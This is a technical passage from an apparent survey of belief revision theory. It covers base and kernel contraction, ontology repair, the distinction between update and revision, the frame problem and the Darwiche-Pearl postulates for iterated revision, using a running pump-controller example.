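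In Nebel's example, a suspect claims to have gone swimming at the beach. You saw that the sun was shining, and you firmly believe that anyone who swims at the beach in sunshine gets a tan. The suspect turns out not to be tanned. If you give the tanning rule the highest priority, your observation the next highest and the suspect's claim the lowest, you conclude that the suspect lied. If all three have equal priority, you can conclude only that exactly one of them is false.

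Two levels of priority are often too few. Nebel cites Ginsberg and Smith, who in 1987 compared the rule that an object can be in only one place with the rule that a room gets stuffy when its ventilation is blocked. Both should outrank ordinary facts, but the second can fail when a window is open, so it should rank below the first.

In January 1983 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote down his reactions to the database paper in *Notes on "On the semantics of updates in databases"* (McCarthy 1983). He suspected that a database needs still more structure than priorities provide. He also noticed that the paper assumes different names stand for different things, so its database could never accept that two employees are the same person. He mentioned Thomas Jefferson, who found it easier to think that two Yankee scientists were lying than that stones had fallen from the sky. Jefferson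 sensibly ranked well-tested regularities above testimony, but he was wrong about meteorites. A program with fixed priorities can likewise hold on to a mistaken rule, however many reports contradict it.

### Partial meet contraction on a base

Nebel and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson connected these methods with AGM. Partial meet contraction works on a belief base A just as it does on a belief set, except that the remainders are subsets of A.

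A remainder must not imply the sentence being given up, so omitting that sentence is not always enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the base {p, p∧q, p∨q, p↔q}. To give up p, the reasoner has to drop p and p∧q, and also either p∨q or p↔q, because those two together imply p. The remainders are therefore {p∨q} and {p↔q}.

Hansson proved that an operation on a base is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies four postulates:

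- Success: if p is not a tautology, A÷p does not imply p.
- Inclusion: A÷p ⊆ A.
- Relevance: if the reasoner drops a sentence q, then some set between A÷p and A does not imply p but would do so with q added.
- Uniformity: if exactly the same subsets of A imply p as imply q, then A÷p = A÷q.

Recovery fails for bases because its proof relied on K containing p→q whenever it contains q, and a base that contains q need not contain p→q. Under relevance, which replaces recovery, a reasoner may drop a sentence only if keeping it could have helped to imply p.

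In Levi's coin example, the base contains "somebody tossed the coin" and "somebody tossed the coin and it landed heads". Giving up the belief in the toss means deleting both sentences, and when the reasoner later accepts the toss again, only the first sentence returns. In Hansson's latchkey example, the base contains "I have my key" and "if I have my key, I can get into the house". Giving up the first sentence leaves the conditional in place, so when the owner finds the key, the belief that they can get into the house returns too. Recovery holds when the base contains the connecting sentence and can fail when it does not, which is the right result in both examples.

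Nebel could still present base contraction as a form of AGM contraction, in which recovery holds. In Doyle's statement of the definition, contraction by x also adds the sentence "if x, then everything in the old base". The added sentence restores recovery and would bring back the belief about heads. It is harmless if the reasoner then accepts ¬x, because ¬x already implies it.

Postulates about the belief set alone can also identify which contractions could have come from a base. For a consistent belief set, partial meet contraction on a finite base can generate an operation if and only if the operation satisfies eight postulates: the five basic AGM postulates other than recovery, plus finitude, symmetry and conservativity. Finitude requires that every possible result consist of the consequences of some subset of one finite list of sentences. Conservativity, which resembles relevance, requires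 that if giving up p removes something that giving up q would keep, the removal must have helped to prevent p from following again.

### Cutting every route to a conclusion

A program can also look for the smallest subsets of the base that imply a conclusion q, instead of the largest subsets that don't. Hansson called these smallest subsets kernels, meaning that each implies q but none of its proper subsets does. An incision function chooses at least one sentence from each kernel, except the empty kernel that every tautology has, and kernel contraction deletes the chosen sentences. Fermé, Saez and Sanz describe kernel contraction as a generalisation of safe contraction, the method Alchourrón and Makinson had published in *Studia Logica*.

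Suppose the controller's base is {p, q, p→q} and it has to give up q. There are two kernels:

- {q}, since q implies itself;
- {p, p→q}.

The controller must delete q and at least one of p and p→q, which leaves {p→q}, {p}, or nothing. The remainders are {p} and {p→q}, so partial meet contraction allows the same three results.

Contraction by q means no longer believing q on any grounds, so the controller must also delete either the sentence about the light or the rule about the pipe, which together still imply q. If the controller only doubts its flow meter, it should delete just the stored sentence q, and it will still believe q because of the other two sentences. Doyle's system does this when the program withdraws a single justification. A designer has to decide which operation the evidence calls for. The choice does not arise for a belief set, where deleting a sentence is the same as no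 longer believing it.

Kernel contraction can also give results that partial meet contraction does not. Suppose the controller's base contains:

- p, from the light;
- p∨q, because it hears a noise that either a running pump or flowing water would make;
- p↔q, from its knowledge of the pipe.

It then has to give up p∧q. The kernels are {p, p↔q} and {p∨q, p↔q}. A natural rule is to delete the least trusted sentence in each kernel. If the controller trusts the light least and the noise most, it deletes p from the first kernel and p↔q from the second, and keeps only p∨q. But it could have kept p as well, because p and p∨q do not together imply p∧q. Partial meet contraction never gives this result, because the only remainders are {p, p∨q} and {p↔q}. The result violates relevance but satisfies the weaker core-retainment condition, because p and p↔q together imply p∧q.

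The controller could also delete p∨q and p↔q, leaving only p. It would still believe p∨q as a consequence of p, but it would no longer have the noise as separate evidence, so it would lose that belief if it later doubted the light. Hansson's smooth kernel contraction rules this out by requiring the reasoner to keep any stored sentence that the remaining ones imply.

A program can convert kernels into remainders, since deleting at least one sentence from every kernel leaves a remainder, provided every deletion is necessary. Whether kernels or remainders are easier to list depends on the base. Suppose a conclusion follows from one fact in ten steps, and the base contains two sentences that would each support each step. These 21 sentences form 1,024 kernels but only 11 remainders, because the program has to remove either the fact or both sentences for one step. If the conclusion instead follows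 from any of ten unrelated pairs of sentences, there are ten kernels and 1,024 remainders.

### Revising a base, once and repeatedly

Under the Levi identity, a reasoner removes whatever contradicts the news and then adds the news, which is usually called internal revision. With a base, the reasoner can also add the news first and then remove the contradiction, which is usually called external revision. External revision is impossible for belief sets because there is only one inconsistent belief set, whereas inconsistent bases can differ from each other.

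The order matters because of the uniformity postulate. Suppose the base is {p, q}, with p from the light and q from the meter. In one case, the controller receives the message "the two readings cannot both be right, and an engineer checked the meter this morning". In a second case, the message is the same except that the engineer checked the light. Each message contradicts the two readings together but neither alone. Under internal revision the controller contracts the same base in both cases, and uniformity requires it to give up the same reading. Under external revision the message is already in the base when the controller chooses, so it can keep the meter reading in the first case and the light reading in the second.

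Adding the news first also allows the reasoner to reject it. In semi-revision, the reasoner adds the news and then restores consistency by deleting either the news or some of the older sentences, whichever it values less. It weighs the news directly against the stored sentences, whereas credibility-limited revision needs a separately supplied set of credible sentences.

Hansson's *In defense of base contraction* (1992) describes the ability to account for repeated changes as the most important advantage of bases. Revising a base produces another base, which the reasoner can revise again by the same method. Some recent memory systems for AI agents rely on this. An AGM revision, by contrast, returns a belief set without the ranking needed for the next revision.

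Repeated changes can still go wrong if the program combines remainders carelessly. Suppose the base is {p, q, r}, where r is "the inspector has called", and the controller learns that p and q are not both true. The remainders are {p, r} and {q, r}. Hansson's method keeps only what they share, r, and loses the information that at least one reading was right. Nebel's 1989 method preserves that information by joining the remainders with "or" into a single sentence, (p∧r) ∨ (q∧r). But if the controller then learns that p and q are both false, it has to delete the whole sentence, and so loses its belief about the inspector, which had nothing to do with the pump. Doyle raises this objection to Nebel's operation in general terms.

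Nebel ranked the stored sentences without ties, so there is always a single best remainder and no need to join several. This does not bring back the flaw of maxichoice contraction, because a base contains disjunctions such as "the pump is on or the inspector has called" only if somebody has written them down.

Doyle objects that such a ranking can make the program discard too much. Suppose the base contains 1,001 readings that are almost equally reliable, and the program learns that if the most reliable one is correct, all the others are wrong. The program keeps that reading and discards the other thousand, which are nearly as reliable. A ranking of single sentences cannot express that many slightly weaker sentences may together outweigh the best one.

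### Should the wording matter?

Marianne Winslett, a database researcher, criticised such methods for their "morbid sensitivity to the syntax of the description of the world". If one operator stores p and q as two sentences and another stores the single sentence p∧q, only the first operator's database keeps q when the pump is found to be off. It seems odd that a program's conclusions about the water should depend on how the same information is divided into sentences. McCarthy had observed in his notes that joining all the sentences of a database with "and" hides its separate parts.

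Nebel replies that the wording matters only as a sign that the reasoner considers some sentences more valuable or better justified than others with the same logical content. He recommends base revision when the stored sentences matter in their own right, as in a legal code or a scientific theory that is almost correct. When the knowledge base merely describes a state of the world, he finds it more plausible to compare worlds, as Dalal does. Ignoring the distinctions between sentences altogether does not help, because simple base revision applied to a whole belief set is full meet revision.

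Nebel also shows that the wording can be replaced by an ordering that gives each sentence of a belief set a degree of relevance, with merely derived sentences at the lowest degree. The revisions generated by such orderings are exactly the prioritized base revisions. They satisfy every AGM postulate except subexpansion, which can fail. For example, suppose each sentence in the base {a, b, c} says that one sensor works. Revising this base after news of failures gives the same result as Satoh's operator, so it violates subexpansion in the same case.

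The reply is convincing only if people write bases with care. If a clerk enters two independent readings as one sentence, the program will keep or discard them together, whether or not the clerk intended that. Designers can reduce the risk by storing each observation as a separate sentence with its source, but no theorem about base revision prevents the problem when observations are combined.

### Foundations and coherence

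Epistemologists disagree about whether a belief needs a traceable justification. Foundationalists hold that every justified belief is either basic or derived from basic beliefs, so a reasoner who loses the support for a derived belief should give it up. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the reasoner's other beliefs, so a reasoner may keep a belief after forgetting or losing the original reason for it, provided it still fits.

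Researchers in belief revision have mostly identified bases with foundationalism and belief sets with coherentism. Nebel (1989), in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision*, illustrates the contrast with a faulty device. A technician believes that the device is working and that, if it is working, its output is 5 volts. On learning that the device is defective, a technician who keeps as many old beliefs as possible may well still believe that the output is 5 volts, since a defective device could produce it. If the technician stores only the two original sentences, deleting "the device is working" also removes the belief that the output is 5 volts. Nebel infers that a theory does not need separate machinery for tracking reasons, because the right contraction tracks them as a side effect.

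Coherentists argue that keeping track of every justification would be too much work for a human mind, and psychologists have found that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Nebel accepts that this may be right in general, but in problem solving he still wants a program to drop conclusions that have lost their support. The two positions are compatible because the psychological evidence is about what people manage to do, and a computer can store justifications easily.

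The Stanford Encyclopedia argues against identifying belief sets with coherentism. A belief set that contains "Paris is the capital of France" also contains "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which people believe only because they believe the first sentence. No coherentist thinks the second sentence helps to justify anything. Logical closure is therefore a poor model of coherence, in which beliefs support each other. If a light, a meter and the hum of a motor all suggest that a pump is running, a coherentist would say that their agreement strengthens each piece of evidence. Neither a belief set nor a belief base represents that added strength.

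Bases fit foundationalism better, but not perfectly, because a base contains sentences that the reasoner holds independently, and these need not be justified. If the controller stores "the pump is on" instead of "the light is lit" and "if the light is lit, the pump is on", the base has no record that the belief depends on the light. If an engineer then declares the light unreliable, somebody has to know which sentences to delete. Doyle's system comes closer to foundationalism because it records what each belief depends on.

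### Ontologies and the failure of recovery

The choice between bases and belief sets matters in practice for ontologies, the formal vocabularies that define the classes and relations in a knowledge graph. Most ontologies are written in description logics, which are designed so that programs can reason with them reliably. A typical ontology contains sentences such as "every centrifugal pump is a pump". The medical vocabulary SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of such sentences, and at one time they implied that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand, though nobody had written that sentence. To remove this implication, editors need to find the few stored sentences that together produce it, which form a kernel. Ontology engineers call kernels "justifications", and some of their editing tools can display them.

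Between 2004 and 2006, Giorgos Flouris, Dimitris Plexousakis and Grigoris Antoniou found that in many description logics, including those behind the web ontology language OWL at the time, no contraction operation can satisfy all six basic AGM postulates.

For example, the waterworks code might be written in a very simple ontology language whose only sentences have the form "every X is a Y", where X and Y are named classes. The ontology states that every pump operator is a supplier and that every supplier is a fee payer. It follows that every pump operator is a fee payer, and the editors want to remove this conclusion.

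1. By success, they have to give up at least one of the two stated sentences.
2. By inclusion, they can keep only sentences that the ontology already implied. That leaves at most one of the two stated sentences.
3. By recovery, adding "every pump operator is a fee payer" to what they kept must restore everything. But this sentence and "every pump operator is a supplier" do not imply that every supplier is a fee payer. Nor does it follow from this sentence and "every supplier is a fee payer" that every pump operator is a supplier.

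In ordinary logic the editors could keep a weaker sentence, such as "every supplier who does not run a pump is a fee payer", and recovery would hold, but the simple language cannot express that sentence.

Richer languages solve this case but have the same problem with relations. Suppose an OWL ontology states that whoever operates something also maintains it. This implies that whoever operates a diesel pump maintains a diesel pump. To give up that conclusion, the editors have to give up the general statement. Adding the conclusion back restores the rule only for diesel pumps, and OWL cannot express a remainder of the general statement that would restore the rest. Flouris and his colleagues proved that a logic allows AGM contraction exactly when such a remainder always exists, meaning that any non-trivial part of a theory can be combined with some part weaker than the whole theory to give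 back the whole.

Márcio Ribeiro and Renata Wassermann proposed replacing recovery with relevance, which partial meet contraction satisfies in any monotonic logic where each conclusion follows from finitely many sentences. In the simple language, relevance lets the editors drop "every supplier is a fee payer" because, together with the sentence they keep, it would imply the unwanted conclusion. For belief sets in classical logic, relevance and recovery are equivalent given the other basic postulates. This suggests that recovery is the wrong way to state the requirement of minimal loss, because recovery depends on the language being able to express the conditional p→q for every pair of sentences.

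### Optimal repairs

Deleting stored sentences is still the most common way to repair an ontology, but it often removes more than necessary. Suppose a knowledge graph records that pump 4 draws from tank 7, that tank 7 is clean and that tank 7 is full. Engineers discover that the graph should not imply that pump 4 draws from a tank that is both clean and full. If they delete the link between the pump and the tank, they also lose the conclusions that pump 4 draws from something clean and that it draws from something full. Both conclusions are acceptable, and together they do not imply the unwanted one, since the clean source and the full source could be different.

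Franz Baader and his colleagues in Dresden define a repair as any knowledge base that follows from the original one and does not imply the unwanted conclusion. A repair is optimal if no other repair implies strictly more. In the example, removing the link and adding "pump 4 draws from something clean" and "pump 4 draws from something full" is a better repair than plain deletion. The result doesn't depend on how the engineers worded the original entries, so Winslett's complaint does not apply to it.

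In 2024 Baader and Wassermann brought this work back to belief revision by using optimal repairs in place of remainders in partial meet contraction. They developed the resulting operations in a general setting that also covers ordinary contraction of belief sets, and proved a representation theorem for them. Almeida and Casals count such repairs among the principled methods now available for maintaining large knowledge bases.

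Optimal repairs can be harder for people to check, because they may contain sentences that no editor wrote, whereas a repair by deletion leaves only familiar ones. Some ontologies also have no optimal repair. Every repair of them has a better one, so any repair a program returns could still be improved.

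## News that the world has changed: update

Somebody looks into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. They then learn that the book is on the table. If a friend with better eyesight tells them so, they can conclude that the magazine is not there. If they are instead told that a robot has since put the book there, they cannot rule out the magazine, which may have been on the table all along. The old beliefs and the new sentence are the same in both cases, but the right conclusions differ.

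In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, presented in 1991, Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that revision is for new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update is for keeping a knowledge base current when the world it describes changes. Most database changes are updates in this sense. For example, "Increase Joe's salary by 5%" records a change in his salary and does not mean that the old figure was wrong.

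### Moving each world separately

Let b stand for "the book is on the table" and m for "the magazine is on the table". Of the four worlds, the knowledge base allows b¬m and ¬bm, and the news b is true in b¬m and bm. The table counts the atoms on which these worlds differ:

| World the knowledge base allows | Distance to b¬m (book only) | Distance to bm (both) |
|---|---|---|
| b¬m (book only) | 0 | 1 |
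| ¬bm (magazine only) | 2 | 1 |

Revision uses the smallest number in the whole table, which is 0. Only b¬m remains, so the reasoner concludes that the magazine is not on the table. Every AGM revision gives this answer, because the news is compatible with the knowledge base. Update uses the smallest number in each row. The world b¬m stays as it is, and ¬bm moves to bm, which differs from it in only one atom. The result allows both b¬m and bm, so the reasoner believes that the book is on the table and has no view on the magazine.

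In general, revision uses one plausibility order for the whole knowledge base and picks the most plausible worlds in which the news is true. Update gives each world its own order of closeness, with that world alone in first place. It replaces each world that the knowledge base allows with the closest worlds in which the news is true, and collects the results. The reasoner doesn't know which allowed world is the actual one, so it works out what the event would have done in each. The robot would have put the book on the table in either case, so its success is no evidence about where the book was before.

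If the knowledge base allows only one world, revision and update each use a single order. The two orders may still differ, because the one for revision reflects how much the reasoner trusts its beliefs, while the one for update reflects the effects of events. The pump controller believes that the pump is on and water is flowing. If it learns that the pump has been off all along, it should still trust its meter and believe that water is flowing. If it learns that somebody has just switched the pump off, it should expect the water to stop.

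### The conditions for update

Katsuno and Mendelzon gave eight conditions, U1 to U8, for an update operator ⋄. U1, U4 and U5 match the revision conditions R1, R4 and R5. The others are different:

- U2: if ψ implies p, then ψ⋄p is equivalent to ψ.
- U3: if ψ and p are both consistent, so is ψ⋄p.
- U6: if ψ⋄p implies q and ψ⋄q implies p, then ψ⋄p and ψ⋄q are equivalent.
- U7: if ψ allows exactly one world, then (ψ⋄p)∧(ψ⋄q) implies ψ⋄(p∨q).
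- U8: (ψ∨χ)⋄p is equivalent to (ψ⋄p)∨(χ⋄p).

R2 requires the reasoner simply to add any news that is compatible with its beliefs, which rules out the magazine. U2 is weaker and covers only news that the knowledge base already implies. U8 requires update to treat each possibility separately. U6 and U7 replace R6 and allow orders that leave some pairs of worlds uncompared. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an operator satisfies all eight conditions exactly when it moves each world to its nearest worlds under such partial orders. Replacing U6 and U7 with a stronger condition, U9, makes the orders complete.

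An update cannot repair an inconsistent knowledge base. Such a knowledge base allows no worlds, so the update has none to change, and the result allows none either. This also follows from U2, because an inconsistent ψ implies every p. Under R3, by contrast, revision by consistent news always produces a consistent result. Suppose a clerk has recorded pump 4 as both on and off. Updating the database with the news that somebody has switched the pump off leaves the contradiction in place. The program has to revise its records first, because the contradiction is a mistake in the records that no change at the waterworks can correct.

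If the starting beliefs are consistent, every axiom for update is a theorem of the logic for revision. Bonanno (2026) proves this in *The logic of KM belief update ...* by translating both sets of postulates into one modal logic. In the version of update with complete orders, the two logics differ in only one axiom, which concerns news that the reasoner did not already disbelieve. The book example is such a case, because the reasoner had not ruled out that the book was on the table. The comparison holds the starting belief set fixed, and Bonanno builds U8 into the models instead of listing it as an axiom.

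### Winslett's operator and the frame problem

Work on update began before its postulates were proposed. Winslett's *Is Belief Revision Harder Than You Thought?* (1986) treated the worlds that a knowledge base allows as possible states of the real world. In 1988 she proposed an operator for reasoning about actions, known as the possible models approach. For each allowed world, it compares the sets of atoms that would have to change to reach each world in which the news is true. It rejects a candidate if another candidate needs only some of the same changes. From ¬bm, reaching bm changes only b, while reaching b¬m changes both b and m, so the operator selects bm.

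Winslett's operator compares difference sets as Satoh's does, but separately for each world. *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) defines operators through the structure of the input sentence, and it too has Winslett's operator as the basic case for update and Satoh's as the natural one for revision. Its algorithm takes exponential time in general, but time linear in the size of the knowledge base under fairly mild assumptions.

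Winslett's operator offers an answer to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, illustrate it with ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 possible states. Flipping one switch affects one bulb, yet a full description of the action would have to cover all 1,024 states. Writing a rule for each fact that each action leaves unchanged is not much better, since 50 actions and 100 facts would need nearly 5,000 rules. With Winslett's operator, the designer states only what the action makes true, and the operator excludes any outcome with unnecessary changes.

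The conditions of Katsuno and Mendelzon do not guarantee this. They require each world to come first in its own order, but the other worlds can follow in any arrangement. An operator may therefore place b¬m nearer to ¬bm than bm is, and the magazine then disappears when the robot puts down the book. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis 2021) gives such an operator for a version in which the robot puts the book on the floor and the magazine jumps onto the table. It proposes a further condition, that an update must not affect beliefs the reasoner can state without the atoms in the news. Under this condition, a reasoner who had no view on the magazine before the robot acted should have none afterwards.

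### What minimal change gets wrong

An operator that minimises change tends to miss the side effects of actions. If the controller believes that the pump is on and water is flowing, and then updates with "the pump is off", Winslett's operator keeps the belief that water is flowing. The designer can repair this by adding the law "water flows only while the pump is on" to the news, but this fix does not always work.

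Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues discuss a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Switch 1 is up, switch 2 is down and the lamp is off. Somebody flips switch 1, so the lamp should come on. Winslett's operator also allows a second outcome, in which switch 2 flips by itself and the lamp stays off. Each outcome needs one change besides switch 1, and neither set of changes contains the other, so the operator leaves both open. Counting the changes also gives a tie. The law restricts which combinations are possible, but it doesn't represent the fact that the switches control the lamp and not the other way round. One remedy is to let actions change only the switches and then compute the state of the lamp from them.

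News in the form of a disjunction causes a different difficulty. Suppose the table is empty and the robot has put the book or the magazine on it, or possibly both. Winslett's operator concludes that exactly one of them is there, because putting both on the table changes more than necessary. U5 forces this result on any operator that handles simpler news sensibly:

1. U5 says that (ψ⋄p)∧q implies ψ⋄(p∧q). Let ψ describe the empty table, let p be "b or m", and let q be b.
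2. Then p∧q is equivalent to b. If the update by "b or m" allows both objects to be on the table, so does the update by b alone.
3. A reasoner who learns only that the robot has put the book on the table would therefore have to allow that the magazine had arrived too.

Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten update operators and found that most of them violate most of the Katsuno–Mendelzon postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable, and judge only two of the operators satisfactory. Some researchers avoid minimal change. Their operators discard everything the knowledge base contains about the atoms in the news and then add the news, which gives the right answer for the empty table. But they can discard too much. If the book is already on the table and the robot has orders to make sure that at least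 one object is there, the robot does nothing, yet the reasoner loses its belief about the book.

The sentence an event makes true doesn't always describe the event adequately. If a coin shows heads and somebody tosses it, the toss makes "heads or tails" true. The knowledge base already implies that sentence, so by U2 the coin still shows heads after the update. Languages designed for describing actions can state that tossing causes heads or causes tails. U3 is also too strong for some purposes, because it requires every update by consistent news to succeed, even one that brings a dead person back to life.

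Minimal change also causes problems over several steps. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott made famous in 1986, somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person. Either the person dies, or the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person survives. Each history departs once from the assumption that things stay as they are, so minimising such departures does not rule out the second. Preferring histories in which changes come as late as possible gives the right answer here but fails on other examples. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* (1999), found that update builds in the same preference. If the controller saw the pump running at eight and learns at eleven that it is off, update places the change as close to eleven as possible, though the pump could equally well have stopped at nine.

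In 1991 Raymond Reiter solved much of the frame problem without minimising anything. For each fact, the designer writes one rule giving the exact conditions under which it will be true after an action. The pump is on after an action if the action was switching it on, or if it was already on and the action was not switching it off. The number of rules then grows with the number of facts, rather than with the number of facts times the number of actions. However, the designer has to know everything that can change each fact. Most later work on actions also states causes explicitly, which seems right, since the size of a change is poor evidence of what an event does.

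### Friedman and Halpern's critique

A reasoner often doesn't know whether to revise or update, because the new information does not show which operation is appropriate. For example, someone who goes to bed believing that the lawn is dry and finds it wet in the morning would sensibly conclude that it rained overnight, and therefore that the road is wet too. Craig Boutilier's generalised update (1998) handles such cases by looking for an event that explains the observation and then applying the event's other effects.

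Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern turned this into a general objection in *Belief Revision: A Critique*. They argue that nobody can judge a postulate until its author says what the beliefs are about, how the reasoner obtained the news and how far the reasoner can trust that news. Even two postulates that Rott had called "beyond controversy" depend on such details.

Two AGM postulates are open to question. Success requires the revised beliefs to include the new information, but a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones will probably not give up that belief after seeing a heavy textbook and a light novel land together once. The other postulate says that learning something one already believes changes nothing. Suppose a controller believes from its light that the pump is on and from its meter that the water is on, and trusts the meter more. If it learns that the two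 are not both on, it gives up its belief about the pump. But if an engineer had first confirmed that the pump was on, the controller would have given up its belief about the water instead. The engineer's report would have left the set of beliefs unchanged but altered how firmly the controller held them.

How a message came about can also carry information that its wording does not. Friedman and Halpern note that a trekker in Nepal who sees that it is raining in Boston also learns that Nepal has cable television. They show that such information can break superexpansion. Suppose a guard writes "pump 1 is off" only during planned maintenance, when both pumps are off and an engineer is on site, and writes "both pumps are off" only after a power cut, when no engineer is there. A controller who knows these habits concludes from the shorter message that both pumps are off and an engineer is present,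 and from the longer one that no engineer is present. Both conclusions are correct, but together they violate superexpansion, because the longer message adds only what the controller had already inferred from the shorter one.

According to Friedman and Halpern, revision requires only that the truth of the sentences not change, so the usual contrast between a static and a changing world is also imprecise. "The book was on the table at noon" meets this requirement even if the book is later moved, whereas "the book is on the table" can become false. With dated sentences, ordinary expansion can handle the robot example. The reasoner believes that exactly one object was on the table at noon and that the magazine has not moved since. Adding "the book was on the table at one o'clock" leaves the magazine's position open. If the reasoner also believed that the book had not moved, the same addition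 would rule the magazine out. Friedman and Halpern prove that a system that performs update comes very close to AGM revision once its sentences carry dates, the remaining difference being that its ranking is only partial.

None of this refutes the representation theorems, and Friedman and Halpern describe a setting in which the AGM postulates hold. In that setting, the sentences have fixed truth values, the reasoner ranks all possibilities, its observations are always true, and it learns nothing from an observation beyond its literal content. Friedman and Halpern regard these assumptions as strong and not always natural. For example, a program that tests circuits reads the values on the wires but never observes a fault directly, so it cannot receive every consistent sentence as an observation.

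The critique does undermine defending a postulate by intuitive appeal alone. A defender of AGM can again have the controller revise by the report itself, "the guard wrote that pump 1 is off", and superexpansion then causes no trouble. But the controller's ranking must now include what it knows about the guard's habits, and the postulates do not help to supply that.

If observations are treated as certain and sentences cannot change their truth value, the reasoner can never observe that the pump is on and later observe that it is off, because one of the observations would have to be false. Update allows both observations, since somebody may have switched the pump off in between.

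## Revising more than once

Suppose the controller has learned that the pump is off, and an hour later another message contradicts what it now believes. It used its ranking of worlds to revise its beliefs after the first message. The AGM postulates gave it a new belief set but no new ranking, so it has no ranking to use for the second message. Wolfgang Spohn made this objection in 1988. According to *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change*, the postulates may capture the logic of a single change completely and still fail to capture repeated change.

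If the second message is compatible with what the reasoner believes after the first, the postulates make the two revisions equivalent to one revision by both messages together. Otherwise, the postulates leave almost everything open. The controller started with the ranking pq 0, ¬pq 1, ¬p¬q 2, p¬q 3. Once it learns ¬p, the postulates put ¬pq alone in first place, but the other three worlds can follow in any of the 13 possible arrangements, including ones unrelated to the old ranking.

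### The epistemic state

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl responded by making revision operate on epistemic states instead of belief sets. An epistemic state E consists of a belief set, Bel(E), together with whatever governs how the reasoner would change its mind. They left the exact form of a state open, but under the AGM postulates every state determines a plausibility order. Revising E by x gives a new state E\*x.

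The AGM postulates carry over, but with a weaker form of extensionality. The original version implied that two reasoners with the same belief set respond alike to the same new information, while the weaker version requires this only if their whole epistemic states are the same.

Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, found that this weakening goes slightly too far. Revising by p and revising by ¬¬p could leave a reasoner with the same beliefs but different rankings, and so with different responses to the next piece of information. They therefore require equivalent information to produce the same ranking as well as the same beliefs.

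### Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates

In the 1997 version, the reasoner learns x first and y second. Each postulate corresponds exactly to a limit on how the ranking may change when the reasoner learns x.

- C1: if y implies x, then Bel(E\*x\*y) = Bel(E\*y). More specific news makes the earlier, vaguer news redundant. In the ranking, worlds where x is true keep their order among themselves.
- C2: if y implies ¬x, then Bel(E\*x\*y) = Bel(E\*y). Later news that contradicts the earlier news cancels it. Worlds where x is false keep their order among themselves.
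- C3: if x ∈ Bel(E\*y), then x ∈ Bel(E\*x\*y). If y alone would lead the reasoner to believe x, it still believes x when it has also been told x beforehand. A world where x is true that ranked strictly ahead of a world where x is false stays strictly ahead.
- C4: if ¬x ∉ Bel(E\*y), then ¬x ∉ Bel(E\*x\*y). Learning x cannot itself cause the reasoner to reject x later. A world where x is true that ranked at least level with a world where x is false stays at least level.

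To see why the two forms match, suppose y is true in exactly two worlds. The result of revising by y shows how the reasoner ranks those two worlds, so a condition on the second revision is also a condition on the ranking produced by the first.

For the controller, the four postulates reduce the 13 arrangements to three. C1 keeps ¬pq ahead of ¬p¬q, C2 keeps pq ahead of p¬q, and C3 keeps ¬p¬q ahead of p¬q. The postulates leave open only how pq compares with ¬p¬q. The old ranking put pq ahead, but the controller has since learned that the pump is off, which favours ¬p¬q.

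### Why C2 needs more than a belief set

Suppose one controller believes that the pump is on and water is flowing, and another believes that the pump is on and no water is flowing. Both learn that the pump is off and no water is flowing, so they now have the same belief set. Then both learn that the pump is on after all.

C2 requires each controller to believe what it would have believed if it had received only the last message. That message is consistent with what each believed at the start, so the first controller must go back to believing that water is flowing and the second that it is not. If revision depended on the belief set alone, they would have to reach the same conclusion. C2 therefore contradicts AGM unless the reasoner carries something over from before the change.

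Freund and Lehmann gave a shorter proof in 1994, when Darwiche and Pearl still stated their postulates for belief sets. They revised an arbitrary consistent belief set K by a contradiction and then by a tautology. A tautology implies the negation of a contradiction, so by C2 the result must be K. But revision by a contradiction always gives the same inconsistent set, so revising that one set by a tautology would have to produce every consistent K, which is impossible.

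Freund and Lehmann kept belief sets and gave up C2. They proposed a postulate under which the old beliefs make no difference once new information contradicts them, and this postulate implies C1, C3 and C4. They added that the AGM framework did not seem the right one for studying repeated revision. Darwiche and Pearl later kept C2 and removed its inconsistency with the AGM postulates by revising epistemic states instead of belief sets.

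It is less clear whether C2 should be kept. Suppose the controller believes that the pump is on and has no view on whether the inspector has called. It receives a message that the pump is off and the inspector has called, then a later correction that the pump is on. C2 requires the controller to go back to having no view on the inspector, although nobody has withdrawn that part of the first message. This may be right if one careless person sent the whole message, but it is wrong if the message combined two independent reports.

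The same example conflicts with Rohit Parikh's relevance axiom, which requires that news about one subject not change beliefs about a separate subject. In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) proved that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates are, in a strong sense, inconsistent with that axiom.

C2 also resembles recovery. If a reasoner believes p, learns ¬p and then learns p again, C2 restores all its original beliefs. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* develops this connection. In a version of the Cleopatra example, the reader of the novel hears from a historian that she had no children, then learns that she had at least one. C2 requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

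### Three policies for moving the ranking

Natural revision, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, changes the ranking as little as possible. The reasoner moves the most plausible worlds where the news is true to the front and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. This preserves as many as possible of the conditionals the reasoner accepts under the Ramsey test.

Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak developed from an idea in Spohn's work, changes the ranking as much as the four postulates allow. It moves every world in which the new information is true ahead of every world in which it is false, and keeps the order within each group the same.

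Booth and Meyer's restrained revision lies between the two. The reasoner moves the best worlds that agree with the news to the front, as in natural revision, and then breaks ties among the other worlds in favour of those that agree with it.

Darwiche and Pearl also proposed an operator that uses numerical ranks. It raises the rank of each world that contradicts the new information by one, and lowers the ranks of all the others equally until the most plausible of them has rank 0.

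Suppose the controller learns ¬p and then learns "the pump is on if and only if water is flowing". The second sentence is true only in pq and ¬p¬q, the two worlds whose order the postulates do not determine.

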